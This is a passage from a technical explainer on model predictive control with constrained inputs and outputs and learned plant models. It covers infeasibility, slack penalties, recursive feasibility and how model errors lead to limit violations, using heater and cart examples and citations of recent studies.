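When x is positive, the strongest correction is u = −1, which gives x(k+1) = 1.2·x(k) − 1. This is smaller than x(k) only if 0.2·x(k) is less than 1, so only if x(k) is below 5. Subtracting 5 from both sides shows what happens elsewhere:

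x(k+1) − 5 = 1.2·(x(k) − 5)

Once the state exceeds 5, its distance from 5 grows by a fifth at every step, even at full correction. From 6, the state moves to 6.2, 6.44 and 6.73. Full correction at every step can hold the state at exactly 5, but no controller can bring it back from beyond 5, even with a perfect model and solver. By symmetry, the same holds below −5.

If the controller has learned a factor of 1.1 instead of 1.2, an error of about 8 per cent, it calculates the boundary as 1/(1.1 − 1) = 10, twice the true value. At x = 6 the learned model predicts that full correction will reduce the state to 5.6, but the state actually rises to 6.2. The model continues to predict a decrease at every step until the state passes 10, nine steps after the start, and only then predicts that the state will keep growing.

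The learned model can also cause the controller to make a recoverable plant unrecoverable with a single permitted command. Suppose the state is 4.5, which is still recoverable, and the target is 7. The controller applies u = 1 and predicts a next state of 5.95, well within the boundary it has calculated for recoverable states. The state actually moves to 6.4, and even full correction then raises it to 6.68.

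Disturbances shrink the recoverable range further. If they can push the state outwards by up to 0.5 per step, only half of the input is left for correction, and the controller can guarantee recovery only from states below 2.5.

### Accidents with saturated actuators

An actuator is saturated when it is at its limit. Stein (2003) points out in *Respect the Unstable* that bounded control can't stabilise an unstable linear system from every starting state. The argument applies to limits on an actuator's speed as well as its range.

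Stein illustrates this with the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some flight conditions, a pitching motion would double in about 0.12 seconds without control. In simulations that limited how fast the control surfaces could move, small commands produced a normal response. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their maximum speed, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge.

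A prototype of the Saab Gripen, about half as unstable, crashed on landing in February 1989. Investigators attributed the crash to unstable oscillations involving saturated actuators. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed for similar reasons in August 1993. The next redesign succeeded. A prototype of the American F-22 also went into unstable oscillations in 1992.

Stein's most serious example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the reaction, which then produced more steam. Before the 1986 accident, operators had withdrawn all but six to eight control rods, although the rules required at least 30, and had switched off several automatic shutdown circuits. As power rose, the controller inserted its three available banks of rods at maximum speed. Stein calls this "too little control authority, applied too slowly".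 The estimated power reached about 100 times the reactor's rating.

His account relies on seminar notes from 1986. Investigators later concluded that the rods' design made them briefly strengthen the reaction as they entered the core, so saturation was only part of the cause.

None of these systems used a learned predictive controller, but they are relevant because the plant was lost even though a saturated actuator is, by definition, within its limits. Stein recommends also limiting the operator's commands and checking that the worst expected disturbance cannot push the plant out of its recoverable region. A designer who calculates that region with a learned model may get it wrong, as in the example with 1.1.

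In Stein's account the hardware at Chernobyl did not fail, but a worn or stuck actuator may not deliver the command at all. If the heater's switch welds shut, the vessel receives 10 kilowatts even when the controller sends a command of zero, which is within the limits. A sticking valve can lag behind its commands, so that a rate limit calculated from the last command no longer reflects how far the valve has to move. Measuring the valve's actual position reveals the difference, which constraining the command does not.

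### Learning a model under unbounded noise

If disturbances have no maximum size, one will eventually push the state in the example with a factor of 1.2 past 5, where the bounded input can no longer bring it back. If the factor is 1 or less, a bounded input can bring the state back from any distance, given time. *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, July 2026) proves what a learning controller can achieve in this second case.

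The plant follows x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t), where the controller knows neither A nor B. Each component of the input must stay between −u_max and u_max. The noise w has zero mean and is independent from step to step. It may be arbitrarily large, but large values must be at least as rare as under a normal distribution, up to a scale factor.

At every step the controller re-estimates A and B by least squares and plans as if the estimates were exact. Near the target it uses MPC. Far away, it calculates the inputs that would bring the estimated plant to zero in a fixed number of steps and scales them down if they are too large. Both methods may use only u_max − C of the input range, which leaves C for random variation that keeps the data informative, as on Google's server floor. The total input therefore can't exceed u_max, however bad the estimates are, and the MPC problem always has a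 solution because there are no limits on the state.

The proof requires the norm of A to be at most 1, meaning that without input or noise the state never moves farther from zero. A stable plant with several states can have a norm above 1, so this condition excludes some plants that a bounded input could control. Lei and colleagues call the condition necessary when inputs are bounded, but that is true only for plants with a single state. The proof also assumes that the inputs can steer the state anywhere in a fixed number of steps, and that the designer knows lower bounds on the inputs' effect and on the noise variance. The designer needs neither a controller that already stabilises the plant nor a known range for A and B.

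If a further inequality linking the horizon, the cost weights, the noise and the input range also holds, then

P(|x(t)| ≤ η(t) + c) ≥ 1 − 3δ for every t ≥ t₁

δ is a small probability that the designer chooses, η(t) shrinks as the estimates improve, and c is a constant that reflects the remaining noise. With δ = 0.01, the state has at least a 97 per cent chance of being within the bound at any given time after t₁. This is weaker than a 97 per cent chance of staying within it throughout, because over 1,000 steps the theorem would allow an average of 30 outside the bound. The constant c follows from the plant and the noise, so an engineer cannot set it to a chosen limit such as 80 degrees.

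The researchers tested the controller only in simulation, on a plant with two states. They set u_max to 6 and C to 3, so half of the input range went to exploration. They used a horizon of five steps, but with the other settings they chose, the theorem's inequality can hold only for horizons longer than 33. The runs therefore illustrate the controller but don't test the theorem.

No controller can guarantee a hard output limit when the noise is unbounded. Suppose the heater had an exact model, but normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree changed the temperature at every step. If the controller aimed for 77 degrees each time, the vessel would exceed its 80-degree limit with a probability of about 0.13 per cent at each step, and about 74 per cent at least once in 1,000 steps. Aiming for 75 would reduce the probability over 1,000 steps to about 0.03 per cent, but no target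 would reduce it to zero, because normally distributed noise can exceed any margin. The engineer can still require the limit to hold with a stated probability, which is called a chance constraint, or penalise violations in the cost function.

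## How are output limits imposed, and when can they not be met?

To enforce an output limit, a solver has to use the model to convert it into limits on the inputs. Even if the heater's controller had an exact model, with b = 1.2 instead of the learned 1.0, the vessel could reach a temperature from which no permitted power meets the limit.

### Turning a temperature limit into a power limit

The limit ŷ(k+1) ≤ 80 contains a predicted temperature. Replacing the prediction with the model equation gives 0.9·y(k) + 1.2·u(k) ≤ 80. The thermometer supplies y(k), so the power is the only unknown:

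u(k) ≤ (80 − 0.9·y(k)) / 1.2

At 78 degrees the power may be at most 8.17 kilowatts. Repeating the substitution gives the limits for the second and third steps:

1.08·u(k) + 1.2·u(k+1) ≤ 80 − 0.81·y(k)

0.972·u(k) + 1.08·u(k+1) + 1.2·u(k+2) ≤ 80 − 0.729·y(k)

Each later limit also includes the heating powers from earlier steps, because most of the heat added in one step is still in the vessel at the next. Heating more now therefore reduces how much the controller may heat later.

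For any linear model, the output limits have the form G·U ≤ Y_max − F·x(k). U lists the planned inputs, G contains the effect of each input on each later output, and F·x(k) gives the predicted outputs if all those inputs were zero. Qin and Badgwell describe how Shell's engineers used their step-response coefficients in this way to combine all the input and output limits in one matrix inequality.

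Most of the constraints are usually output limits. *Introduction to Model Predictive Control* (Ławryńczuk, 2022) counts four limits for every planned input move and two for every predicted output. A problem the size of Shell's furnace controller, with nine planned moves and 90 predicted temperatures, would have 36 limits on inputs and up to 180 on outputs.

The range limits on the inputs form a box that stays the same from cycle to cycle. The output limits exclude parts of this box, and the excluded parts change with the measured state because x(k) appears on the right-hand side. If the model is a neural network, the boundaries of these parts are curved. In some states the output limits exclude the whole box, so no input within its range can meet them.

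### The heater at 95 degrees

Suppose someone pours hot liquid into the vessel and the thermometer reads 95 degrees. With the heater off, the next temperature is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 degrees. The formula above gives a maximum heater power of −4.6 kilowatts, which would mean cooling the vessel. The heater can't cool, so the problem is infeasible. This happens at every temperature above 80/0.9, or about 88.9 degrees.

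If no plan satisfies all the constraints, the solver reports this and returns no value for the heater power, even when an operator would simply turn the heater off. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) points out that an auxiliary controller then has to supply the input.

Ławryńczuk mentions two simple fallbacks, repeating the last input or using the input that the previous plan had scheduled for this step. Either can be a poor choice. If the heater had been holding the vessel at 80 degrees with 6.67 kilowatts, repeating that power would give readings of 93.5, 92.2, 90.9, 89.8 and 88.9, and the problem would become feasible again only at the fifth. With the heater off instead, the vessel would be at 77 degrees after two steps. If the heater had been warming a cooler vessel at its full 10 kilowatts when the hot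 liquid arrived, repeating the input would take the vessel past the trip level of 100 degrees in three steps.

A controller can also apply the output limit only from a later step onwards, as Shell's furnace controller did. If the heater's controller ignored the first predicted temperature, its problem would be feasible for current temperatures up to 80/0.81, or 98.8 degrees. But it would also ignore preventable violations at the next step.

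### Slack variables and exact penalties

The usual remedy is to soften the output limits with slack, ε. With J as the original cost, the heater's problem becomes

minimise J + Σ (λ₁·ε(k+j) + λ₂·ε(k+j)²)

subject to ŷ(k+j) ≤ 80 + ε(k+j) and ε(k+j) ≥ 0

For any plan, the slack with the lowest penalty is the amount by which the predicted temperature exceeds 80 degrees, or zero if it doesn't. The power limits stay hard, and so does the model equation, because a plan that violates it describes something the plant cannot do.

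With λ₁ large enough, the plan at 95 degrees is 0, 2.5 and 6.7 kilowatts, with predicted temperatures of 85.5, 80 and 80. The slack is 5.5 degrees in the first step and zero afterwards.

A linear penalty has a useful property called exactness: if its weight is large enough, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard problem whenever the hard problem has one. The reason is short. Let V(ε) be the lowest cost the controller could achieve if someone raised the limit by ε. Raising the limit helps or makes no difference, so V falls or stays level. The rate at which it falls at ε = 0 is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, z. In a convex problem each further degree saves no more than the one before it, so

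V(ε) ≥ V(0) − z·ε

Adding the linear penalty to both sides gives

V(ε) + λ₁·ε ≥ V(0) + (λ₁ − z)·ε

If λ₁ is greater than z, any positive slack adds more penalty than it removes from the rest of the objective, so the optimiser chooses ε = 0. With several limits, each weight must exceed its own multiplier. A purely quadratic penalty is never exact when z is positive, because its slope is zero at ε = 0 and a very small violation adds almost no penalty. Schoellig and colleagues therefore recommend both terms, the linear one for exactness and the quadratic one to discourage large violations.

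*Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) is an early study of this approach. The approach is difficult to apply because the multiplier changes with the state. In the heater's simplest problem it was 10, because the target was 5 degrees above the limit. Suppose the controller also penalises changes in power by adding (u − u_last)² to its cost. The vessel is at 88 degrees, the last power was 8 kilowatts, and the controller plans one step ahead. The hard problem has a solution, 0.67 kilowatts, which brings the vessel to exactly 80 degrees, but the penalty on such a large cut in power raises the multiplier to about 22. A linear weight of 15 exceeds the multiplier in the simplest problem but not in this one, so the softened controller would choose 2.4 kilowatts and leave the vessel at 82.1 degrees after that step, even though the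 limit could have been met.

The multipliers also change when the cost function changes. In *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026), a neural network chooses the cost weights for a controller that must stay within road boundaries and avoid other agents. The tracking weights at each step have a fixed sum to keep the multipliers bounded, so that a single fixed slack penalty exceeds them in practice.

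Choosing a very large weight can also cause problems. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large linear term can be detrimental. One reason is that when one term of the objective is millions of times larger than the others, rounding errors can obscure the smaller terms.

### What is lost when there is no hard solution

At 95 degrees the slack lets the controller find a solution, but the vessel still exceeds its limit. The weights determine how large the violation is, how long it lasts and, if there are several limits, which of them is violated.

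Suppose a recipe requires at least 82 degrees, the vessel's limit is still 80, and the controller minimizes only the penalties for violating these two limits. If both penalties are linear and the one on the upper limit is weighted three times as heavily, the controller holds the vessel at 80 degrees, 2 degrees below what the recipe requires. If both are quadratic with the same weights, it violates both limits and runs the vessel at 80.5 degrees. An engineer who considers the upper limit more important would normally want the first result.

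*ElastiQP* (Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues, 2026) uses linear penalties for this reason. In its example, a robot is backed into a corner while an obstacle moves towards it, so it can't avoid both the walls and the obstacle. The robot collides with the obstacle if the penalty for the walls is higher, and leaves its workspace if the penalty for the obstacle is higher.

Softening also adds computing time, because a problem with n unknowns and p limits normally grows to n + p unknowns and 2p limits. A robot's controller may have to solve it a thousand times a second. Morton and colleagues avoid the extra unknowns by capping each limit's multiplier at its penalty weight. This works because a multiplier can be arbitrarily large with hard limits but never exceeds the weight of a linear penalty. A limit is violated only if its multiplier has reached the cap. On infeasible problems, their solver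 returned a usable solution up to 40 times faster than the best alternative.

An engineer can also cap the slack. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) gives the example of a product concentration with a soft limit of 2.4 moles per litre and a somewhat higher hard limit. The hard limit bounds the predicted violation, but it also means the problem can again become infeasible. If the heater's slack were capped at 10 degrees, its problem would again have no solution above 100 degrees.

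### How industrial products handled output limits

Engineers ran into this problem soon after they first put hard output limits into industrial controllers. According to Qin and Badgwell, Shell's quadratic program of the 1980s had no clear way to recover when a disturbance made it infeasible. Soft limits did not fully satisfy its users, because they allowed small violations of every limit, including those that should never be broken. That objection applies to quadratic penalties, which were the usual way to soften limits.

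By 1999, most products in the survey had some method of recovery. Almost all of them solved two problems in each cycle, first calculating where the process should settle (the steady state) and then planning how to get there.

In the steady-state calculation, every product enforced hard limits on the inputs, since sensible input limits can always be met. Four products, DMC-plus, SMOC, MVC and Process Perfecter, allowed soft output limits, because a large disturbance may need more correction than the inputs can provide. For example, if a nearby furnace alone warmed the heater's vessel to 85 degrees, no heater power would let it settle at 80. Qin and Badgwell warn that the calculation could become infeasible in the remaining products unless users took other precautions.

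In the second calculation, every product except DMC-plus enforced soft output limits. DMC-plus treated a limit as a target whose weight rose sharply when the output came close to the limit. PFC, HIECON and NOVA-NLC also offered hard output limits. In PFC and HIECON, the engineer ranked these hard limits, and the controller dropped the least important ones when it could not meet them all.

Hard output limits can also destabilise some plants whose output first moves in the wrong direction. In a boiler, for example, adding cold water can make the water level fall before it rises, because steam bubbles in the water collapse. Holding such an output exactly at its limit can require larger and larger inputs.

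Some products shut off when they could not meet a constraint. A tank's level keeps rising as long as more flows in than out, so DMC-plus required such outputs to stop changing by the end of its plan. If a disturbance made that impossible, the product issued a warning and turned itself off, leaving operators and simpler feedback loops to control the plant. Qin and Badgwell suggest softening this requirement too, since the next cycle's problem might be feasible again.

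### Newer ways to soften limits

Recent learned controllers also combine hard input limits with soft output limits. In *Deep Koopman Economic Model Predictive Control of a Pasteurisation Unit*, Valábek, Horváthová and Klaučo (2025) fitted a neural-network model to about half an hour of data from a laboratory pasteuriser. The heater's power had hard limits of 0.25 and 1 kilowatt. Two product temperatures had soft lower limits of 72.5 and 73°C, which the controller might be unable to maintain if a cold batch arrived or the feed pump failed to close.

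Each of these temperature limits had two slacks. The first allowed a violation of up to half a degree, with a penalty weight only slightly higher than the weight on heater power. The second had no upper bound and a penalty weight 105 times that on heater power, because product below the safe temperature has to be thrown away. A batch that is even slightly too cool is lost completely, but a penalty per degree keeps the problem convex. In simulation, the controller had 32 per cent lower total costs than one with a conventional linear model. Softening a food-safety limit is defensible here only because underheated product is discarded.

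Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung (2025), in *Relaxed barrier function based model predictive control with hard input constraints*, replace slacks with a smooth penalty. An ordinary barrier function charges −ln(s), where s is the distance to the limit. The charge becomes infinite at the limit, so it offers no help to a plant that is already beyond it. The relaxed version switches to a quadratic once s falls below a chosen distance δ:

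½·[((s − 2δ)/δ)² − 1] − ln(δ)

The two pieces have the same value and slope at s = δ. The quadratic stays finite beyond the limit, so the problem has a solution in every state. If the input limits are simple ranges, the solver can stop after any number of iterations and still return a permitted input. An earlier version of the method also relaxed the input limits, so the controller had to clip its commands afterwards, and this clipping could worsen performance or destabilise the plant.

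The relaxed barrier is not an exact penalty. With δ at 1 degree and a weight of 1, a warm heater with a target of 85 degrees would settle at 82.7. With a weight of 10, it would settle at 79.2, which is lower than the limit requires. Castroviejo-Fernandez and Leung prove that the plant returns to its resting point from a region of states, but acknowledge that it may violate its limits on the way. It stays within them if it starts from a smaller set of states.

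Another way to decide which limits can be relaxed is to rank them by priority. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. The limit that prevents a collision stayed hard, but the controller could relax the limit on jerk (how abruptly the braking changes) first, and then the limit on braking.

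After 2.5 seconds, the pedestrian's position suddenly shifted by one metre. A neural network trained to recognise infeasible problems indicated that relaxing the jerk limit alone would not be enough, so the controller also relaxed the braking limit. About a second later, it needed to relax only the jerk limit again, and the car stopped before the pedestrian. With ordinary slacks, one set of weights mainly relaxed the jerk limit and another mainly relaxed the braking limit. Quan and colleagues argue that tuning weights cannot guarantee a strict order in which limits are relaxed, and that the tuning becomes harder with every additional slack.

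Their guarantee holds only if the pedestrian's movement and the errors of the networks that estimate how far to relax each limit stay within bounds. If the movement exceeds its bound, the algorithm reports a failure and exits. A designer also has to make sure the brakes can deliver the harder braking, because relaxing the limit in software does not give the car more grip.

### A cart that can no longer stop

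The heater at 95 degrees was already above its limit, but a plant can also be within all its limits and still be certain to exceed one later. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety over all future times.

Suppose the position of a cart on a straight track must not exceed 1 metre. The cart is at 0.8 metres, which is within the limit, but it is moving towards the end at 1 metre per second and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. Stopping from speed v with braking a takes a distance of v²/(2a), which is 0.5 metres here, and only 0.2 metres are left. Even with full braking from this moment, the cart passes the 1-metre mark after about 0.23 seconds at 0.77 metres per second and comes to rest at 1.3 metres.

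The highest safe speed at 0.8 metres follows from setting the stopping distance equal to the remaining distance:

v²/(2 × 1) = 0.2, so v = √0.4 ≈ 0.63 metres per second

A cart at position p, moving towards the end at speed v, is safe if p + v²/2 ≤ 1. During full braking this sum stays constant, because the stopping distance shrinks by the distance the cart covers. A cart that satisfies the condition can therefore keep satisfying it, so these states form an invariant set.

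A controller with a short horizon may not predict a violation until it is too late to prevent it. Suppose the controller runs every 0.1 seconds and predicts two steps ahead. At 0.8 metres and 1 metre per second, it predicts that full braking will bring the cart to 0.895 metres and then to 0.98. Both positions are permitted, so the problem is feasible, even though the cart would reach 0.98 metres too fast to stop before the limit. The cart brakes, and because the model is exact, 0.1 seconds later it is at 0.895 metres, moving at 0.9 metres per second. Now even full braking leads to 0.98 and then 1.055 metres, so the problem is infeasible.

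Slack would not help the cart. The softened controller would brake fully, which is the best it can do, and the cart would still run past the end. To prevent this, the controller has to refuse the plans that lead to such states in the first place. (With a wrong model it may also misjudge which states these are.)

### Recursive feasibility

The short-sighted cart controller's problem is not recursively feasible, since it had a solution at one step and none at the next. The standard way to obtain recursive feasibility is to require every predicted trajectory to end in a terminal set, X_f, that comes with a simple control rule κ. The set and the rule have to satisfy three conditions for every state x in X_f:

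- x is within the output limits.
- The input κ(x) is within the input limits.
- The model's next state under κ(x) is again in X_f.

For the cart, X_f could contain all states in which it stands still at 1 metre or less, and κ could apply zero force. The proof then uses the current plan to build one for the next step.

1. At time k, the solver finds inputs u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}. The predicted states x₀, x₁, …, x_N satisfy all the limits, and x_N is in X_f.
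2. The controller applies u₀, and the plant moves to a new state, x(k+1). **This new state equals the predicted state x₁. Here the proof uses an exact model and the absence of unexpected disturbances.**
3. At time k+1, consider the plan u₁, …, u_{N−1}, κ(x_N). It is the rest of the old plan with one input from the simple rule added at the end.
4. Starting from x₁, this plan passes through x₂, …, x_N, which all satisfied the limits at time k. The added input κ(x_N) is permitted because x_N is in X_f, and it leads to another state in X_f, which is also within the limits.
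5. The new problem therefore has at least one solution. The same argument applies at the next step, and so on indefinitely.

The solver can find a better plan than the shifted one, which the proof uses only to show that at least one permitted plan always exists. The plant reaches the predicted state x₁ in every cycle, and x₁ satisfies the limits, so the real outputs also stay within their limits.

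Only the second step relies on the model matching the plant. If the cart's brakes are weaker than the model predicts, the cart arrives somewhere other than x₁, and the rest of the old plan may no longer stop it in time. The fourth step relies on the limits staying where they were. Quan and colleagues explicitly assume that an obstacle will not come closer than the controller predicted. The pedestrian in their simulation violated this assumption, so they had to relax other limits. If the problem has rate limits, the state must also include the last input.

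The same argument appears in proofs for very different controllers. *SDC-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025) applies it to a quadrotor, where κ is a linear feedback rule calculated for the aircraft's equilibrium and the designer computes the terminal set before the flight. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) applies it to a controller that plans with recorded trajectories. A window of recent inputs and outputs replaces the state, and the proof also requires weights for the recordings that reproduce the shifted plan.

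A larger terminal set lets the plant move more freely. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021), a tutorial, recommends a large set because a small one shrinks the set of states from which the problem has a solution. If every plan has to end with the cart at rest, a controller with a horizon of 0.2 seconds can't let the cart go faster than 0.2 metres per second, however far away the end of the track is. A horizon of 0.5 seconds raises that limit to 0.5 metres per second. If the terminal set contains every state from which the cart can still stop before the end of the track, even the shortest horizon allows the full 0.63 metres per second at 0.8 metres.

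## How does a wrong model turn a satisfied constraint into a real violation?

In its first cycle, the heater's controller sent 9.8 kilowatts and predicted a temperature of exactly 80 degrees, using the learned b of 1.0. Each kilowatt really adds 1.2 degrees, so the next reading is 70.2 + 1.2 × 9.8 = 81.96 degrees. The vessel is almost 2 degrees too hot even though the solver satisfied every constraint. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the guarantee of predictive control as relating to a particular model.

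### The heater settles above its limit

The controller now measures 81.96 degrees. Without power the vessel would cool to 73.76, so the model leaves room for 6.24 kilowatts, and the real vessel goes to 81.25. In every cycle the controller applies the most power its model allows, u = 80 − 0.9·y(k). Putting this into the true equation gives

y(k+1) = 0.9·y(k) + 1.2·(80 − 0.9·y(k)) = 96 − 0.18·y(k)

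The temperature settles at y = 96/1.18, or 81.36 degrees. The controller then applies 6.78 kilowatts and predicts 80 degrees at every step. Each prediction starts from the latest measured temperature but repeats the same error of 0.2 degrees per kilowatt, so it is 1.36 degrees too low.

Feedback still helps a great deal. If the controller carried out its original plan and then held the planned 8 kilowatts without measuring the temperature again, the vessel would pass the 90-degree alarm level at the tenth step and approach 96 degrees.

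| Step | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback with bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.96 | 81.96 | 81.96 |
| 2 | 83.36 | 81.25 | 81.01 |
| 3 | 84.63 | 81.38 | 81.06 |
| 10 | 90.56 | 81.36 | 80.49 |
| Eventually | 96 | 81.36 | 80 |

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the true b were 1.0 and the learned b were 1.2, the vessel would settle at 78.4 degrees. Some production would be lost, but the temperature would stay within its limit.

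### What bias correction removes

The last column of the table shows the results with the bias correction that most industrial controllers use. The model runs alongside the plant and receives the same commands but no measurements. The controller then adds the latest difference between the measured and modeled temperatures to its predictions. Qin and Badgwell found that all but two of the products they surveyed used this form of feedback for stable processes. The other two used a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by weighing each measurement against the model.

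Suppose the model's temperature also starts at 78 degrees. The difference between the vessel and the model is then zero at first, and the first command is 9.8 kilowatts as before. After that step the model is at 80 degrees and the vessel is at 81.96, so the controller adds 1.96 degrees to its predictions and cuts the power to 6.04 kilowatts. The difference keeps growing until it reaches 13.3 degrees, when the vessel is at exactly 80.

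The correction removes the lasting excess but not the first overshoot, because the controller can correct an error only after it occurs. The correction is also slow in this example, since the excess shrinks by only about a tenth per step after the third step. Adding a constant to the predicted output amounts to assuming a constant disturbance at the output, and Qin and Badgwell report that this assumption leads to sluggish correction of disturbances that enter at the input. A wrong heater gain acts like an input disturbance because it adds unexpected heat in every step. If the controller instead treated the latest one-step error as extra heat entering in each future step, the temperature would dip to 78.9 degrees and then stay within half a degree of 80 from the fourth step onwards.

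The simple correction fails altogether on unstable plants and on integrating plants, such as a filling tank. Vendors added fixes for these plants, and Qin and Badgwell judge that control of noisy integrating plants was often poor as a result.

Lasting offsets also appear in recent hardware tests. *LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a full-size driverless race car that stayed left of its reference line for an entire lap of an oval track, even though its steering commands never exceeded their limits. The likely causes were a steering offset, the uneven weight distribution that teams use on ovals, or both, and the model included neither.

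A wrong model leads to a violation only if the plant runs closer to the limit than the size of the model's error. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025) found a persistent offset on an industrial test bench even though a Gaussian process had already corrected the physical model, but the wrench's hammer stayed within its 12-millimetre limit in a test with moderate resistance. A small quadrotor in *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) also respected its constraint, although its model came entirely from simulation and it followed its path less accurately than in simulation.

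### The cart has nothing left to correct with

The heater's controller could lower the power after the high reading. But once the cart on its one-metre track is braking fully, its controller cannot slow it any faster.

Its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second squared. Suppose a learned model puts the figure at 1.25. At 0.8 metres, the model then calculates the highest safe speed as

v²/(2 × 1.25) = 0.2, so v = √0.5 ≈ 0.71 metres per second

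With the true braking, the speed limit is 0.63 metres per second. A cart that arrives at 0.71 metres per second and immediately brakes fully needs 0.25 metres to stop. It passes the end of the permitted track at 0.32 metres per second and stops 5 centimetres beyond it.

The error shows up after one step of 0.1 seconds. The cart is then at 0.866 metres and moving at 0.61 metres per second, and even the optimistic model predicts that it needs more distance to stop than is left. The optimisation problem had a solution one step earlier but is now infeasible. Bias correction would give the controller a better estimate of how well the brakes work, but even a perfect estimate would lead to the same command, full braking. Feedback can't correct for the error once the actuator is saturated, so the controller would have needed the better estimate before the cart reached 0.8 metres.

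For a controller that starts braking at the last moment its model allows, the overshoot is

remaining distance × (modelled braking / true braking − 1)

The same 25 per cent error that costs 5 centimetres over 0.2 metres costs 5 metres over 20.

Controllers that minimise time are especially prone to this, because the fastest plan usually runs the actuators at their limits. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, trained a neural network to copy a time-minimising controller that swings up a pendulum on a rotating arm. They added a second, simpler controller that corrects the command when the pendulum departs from the model's prediction. In simulations with altered masses, lengths and friction, this raised the success rate overall. The combination also worked on the real pendulum, though with rapid trembling near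 the upright position, which De Baecke and colleagues attribute to sensor noise and remaining model error.

### Data that vary too little

A model can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong in a way that matters for control. Suppose an old thermostat held the heater's vessel at 70 degrees for a month with a constant 5.83 kilowatts. The true equation fits this record, since 0.9 × 70 + 1.2 × 5.83 = 70. But 0.95 × 70 + 0.6 × 5.83 also equals 70, so a model with coefficients 0.95 and 0.6 fits the record without error. It also predicts the right final temperature for every constant power.

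A controller with that model applies 9.83 kilowatts at 78 degrees, and the vessel jumps to 82. The controller then cuts the power to 3.5 kilowatts, and the vessel falls back to 78. The vessel keeps alternating between these two temperatures, breaking the limit at every second step, although the model predicts 80 degrees every time.

Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, measured how large this effect can be in buildings. They trained neural networks on data from 64 simulated houses and used them, without further training, to control the heating in 32 other simulated houses for a month. The heating power had hard limits, while the indoor temperature had soft limits of 20 to 21°C at night and at weekends and 17 to 24°C on weekdays.

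One training set came from ordinary thermostat operation. In another, the heating ramped between off and full power regardless of the temperature. The table gives the average results for the simplest type of network.

| | Ordinary data | Ramped data |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error under ordinary operation | 0.07 K | 0.27 K |
| Prediction error under predictive control | 3.56 K | 0.26 K |
| Discomfort cost | 80,915 | 30 |
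| Heating cost | 283 | 577 |

An engineer who tested the two networks on ordinary operating data would have chosen the wrong one. With that network, the controller would have used about half as much heating as with the other, but the discomfort penalty would have been more than 2,000 times as high, which suggests that many of the houses were left cold. Two other, more complex types of network showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, with errors of 1.1 and 1.3 K under predictive control.

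These houses are simulated, and the controllers had perfect weather forecasts. But the result agrees with Google's experience on a real server floor, where data from random settings produced a better model than ordinary records did. Raisch and colleagues point out that occupants limit how much anyone can vary the heating in a real house, so they propose varying it in simulation instead.

### Operation outside the data

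Even varied data describe the plant only under the conditions in which they were recorded. In *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction*, Beerwerth, Tischbein and Alrifaee (2026) tested the effect of changing friction, which no sensor measured. They raced 1:18-scale cars around a 12-metre course with a controller that plans directly from recorded trajectories. The cars ran either on rubber tyres or on the same tyres covered with a smooth, slippery film. For each set, the team recorded about 700 seconds of driving at seven speeds.

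A car on slippery tyres was a median of 1.5 centimetres off its course when the controller used recordings from those tyres. When the controller used recordings from rubber tyres instead, it overestimated the grip and the distance doubled to 3.0 centimetres, although the car also lapped slightly faster. Underestimating the grip reduced the distance. A car on rubber tyres was 0.7 centimetres off its course with recordings from slippery tyres, compared with 1.1 centimetres with recordings from rubber tyres, partly because it drove about 5 per cent slower.

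Mixing both sets of recordings worked almost as well as using the right one, because the car's last few movements are usually enough to tell which recordings match. In a simulation of a full-size car, the mixed version had its largest errors at the start of manoeuvres and where the friction changed. At those moments, the future motion already depends on the new friction, but the recent measurements do not yet reflect it.

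The same simulation included a track that the controller had no recordings from. With the speed capped at 20 metres per second, the car completed its laps. Without the cap, 68 per cent of the planned speeds were higher than any in the recordings, and the controller failed.

Beerwerth and colleagues measured distances from a course, while two other studies report constraint violations. In *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026), a 5 per cent error in the tyre parameters made an unmodified controller violate its constraints on a simulated Formula One circuit, and adding a safety margin prevented this. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) took models learned at a friction coefficient of 1.0 and tested them unchanged at lower friction. At 4 metres per second, the planner alone was unsafe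 on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts at a coefficient of 0.85 and on 7 at 0.70. Adding a filter after the planner reduced these numbers to 0 and 1, and the filter never had to relax an actuator limit.

### Drift, wear and repair

A model that was accurate when trained can become wrong when the system changes. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that can significantly alter how a quadrotor responds, including a new payload, a replaced propeller and a worn motor. *Context-Aware Deep Lagrangian Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2025) measured the effect of ignoring such a change, using predictive control of a robot arm that carried loads of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms through fast movements. Adapting the learned model to the load reduced the position error by 28, 58 and 62 per cent respectively compared with a fixed model, so the fixed model did relatively worse as the load grew.

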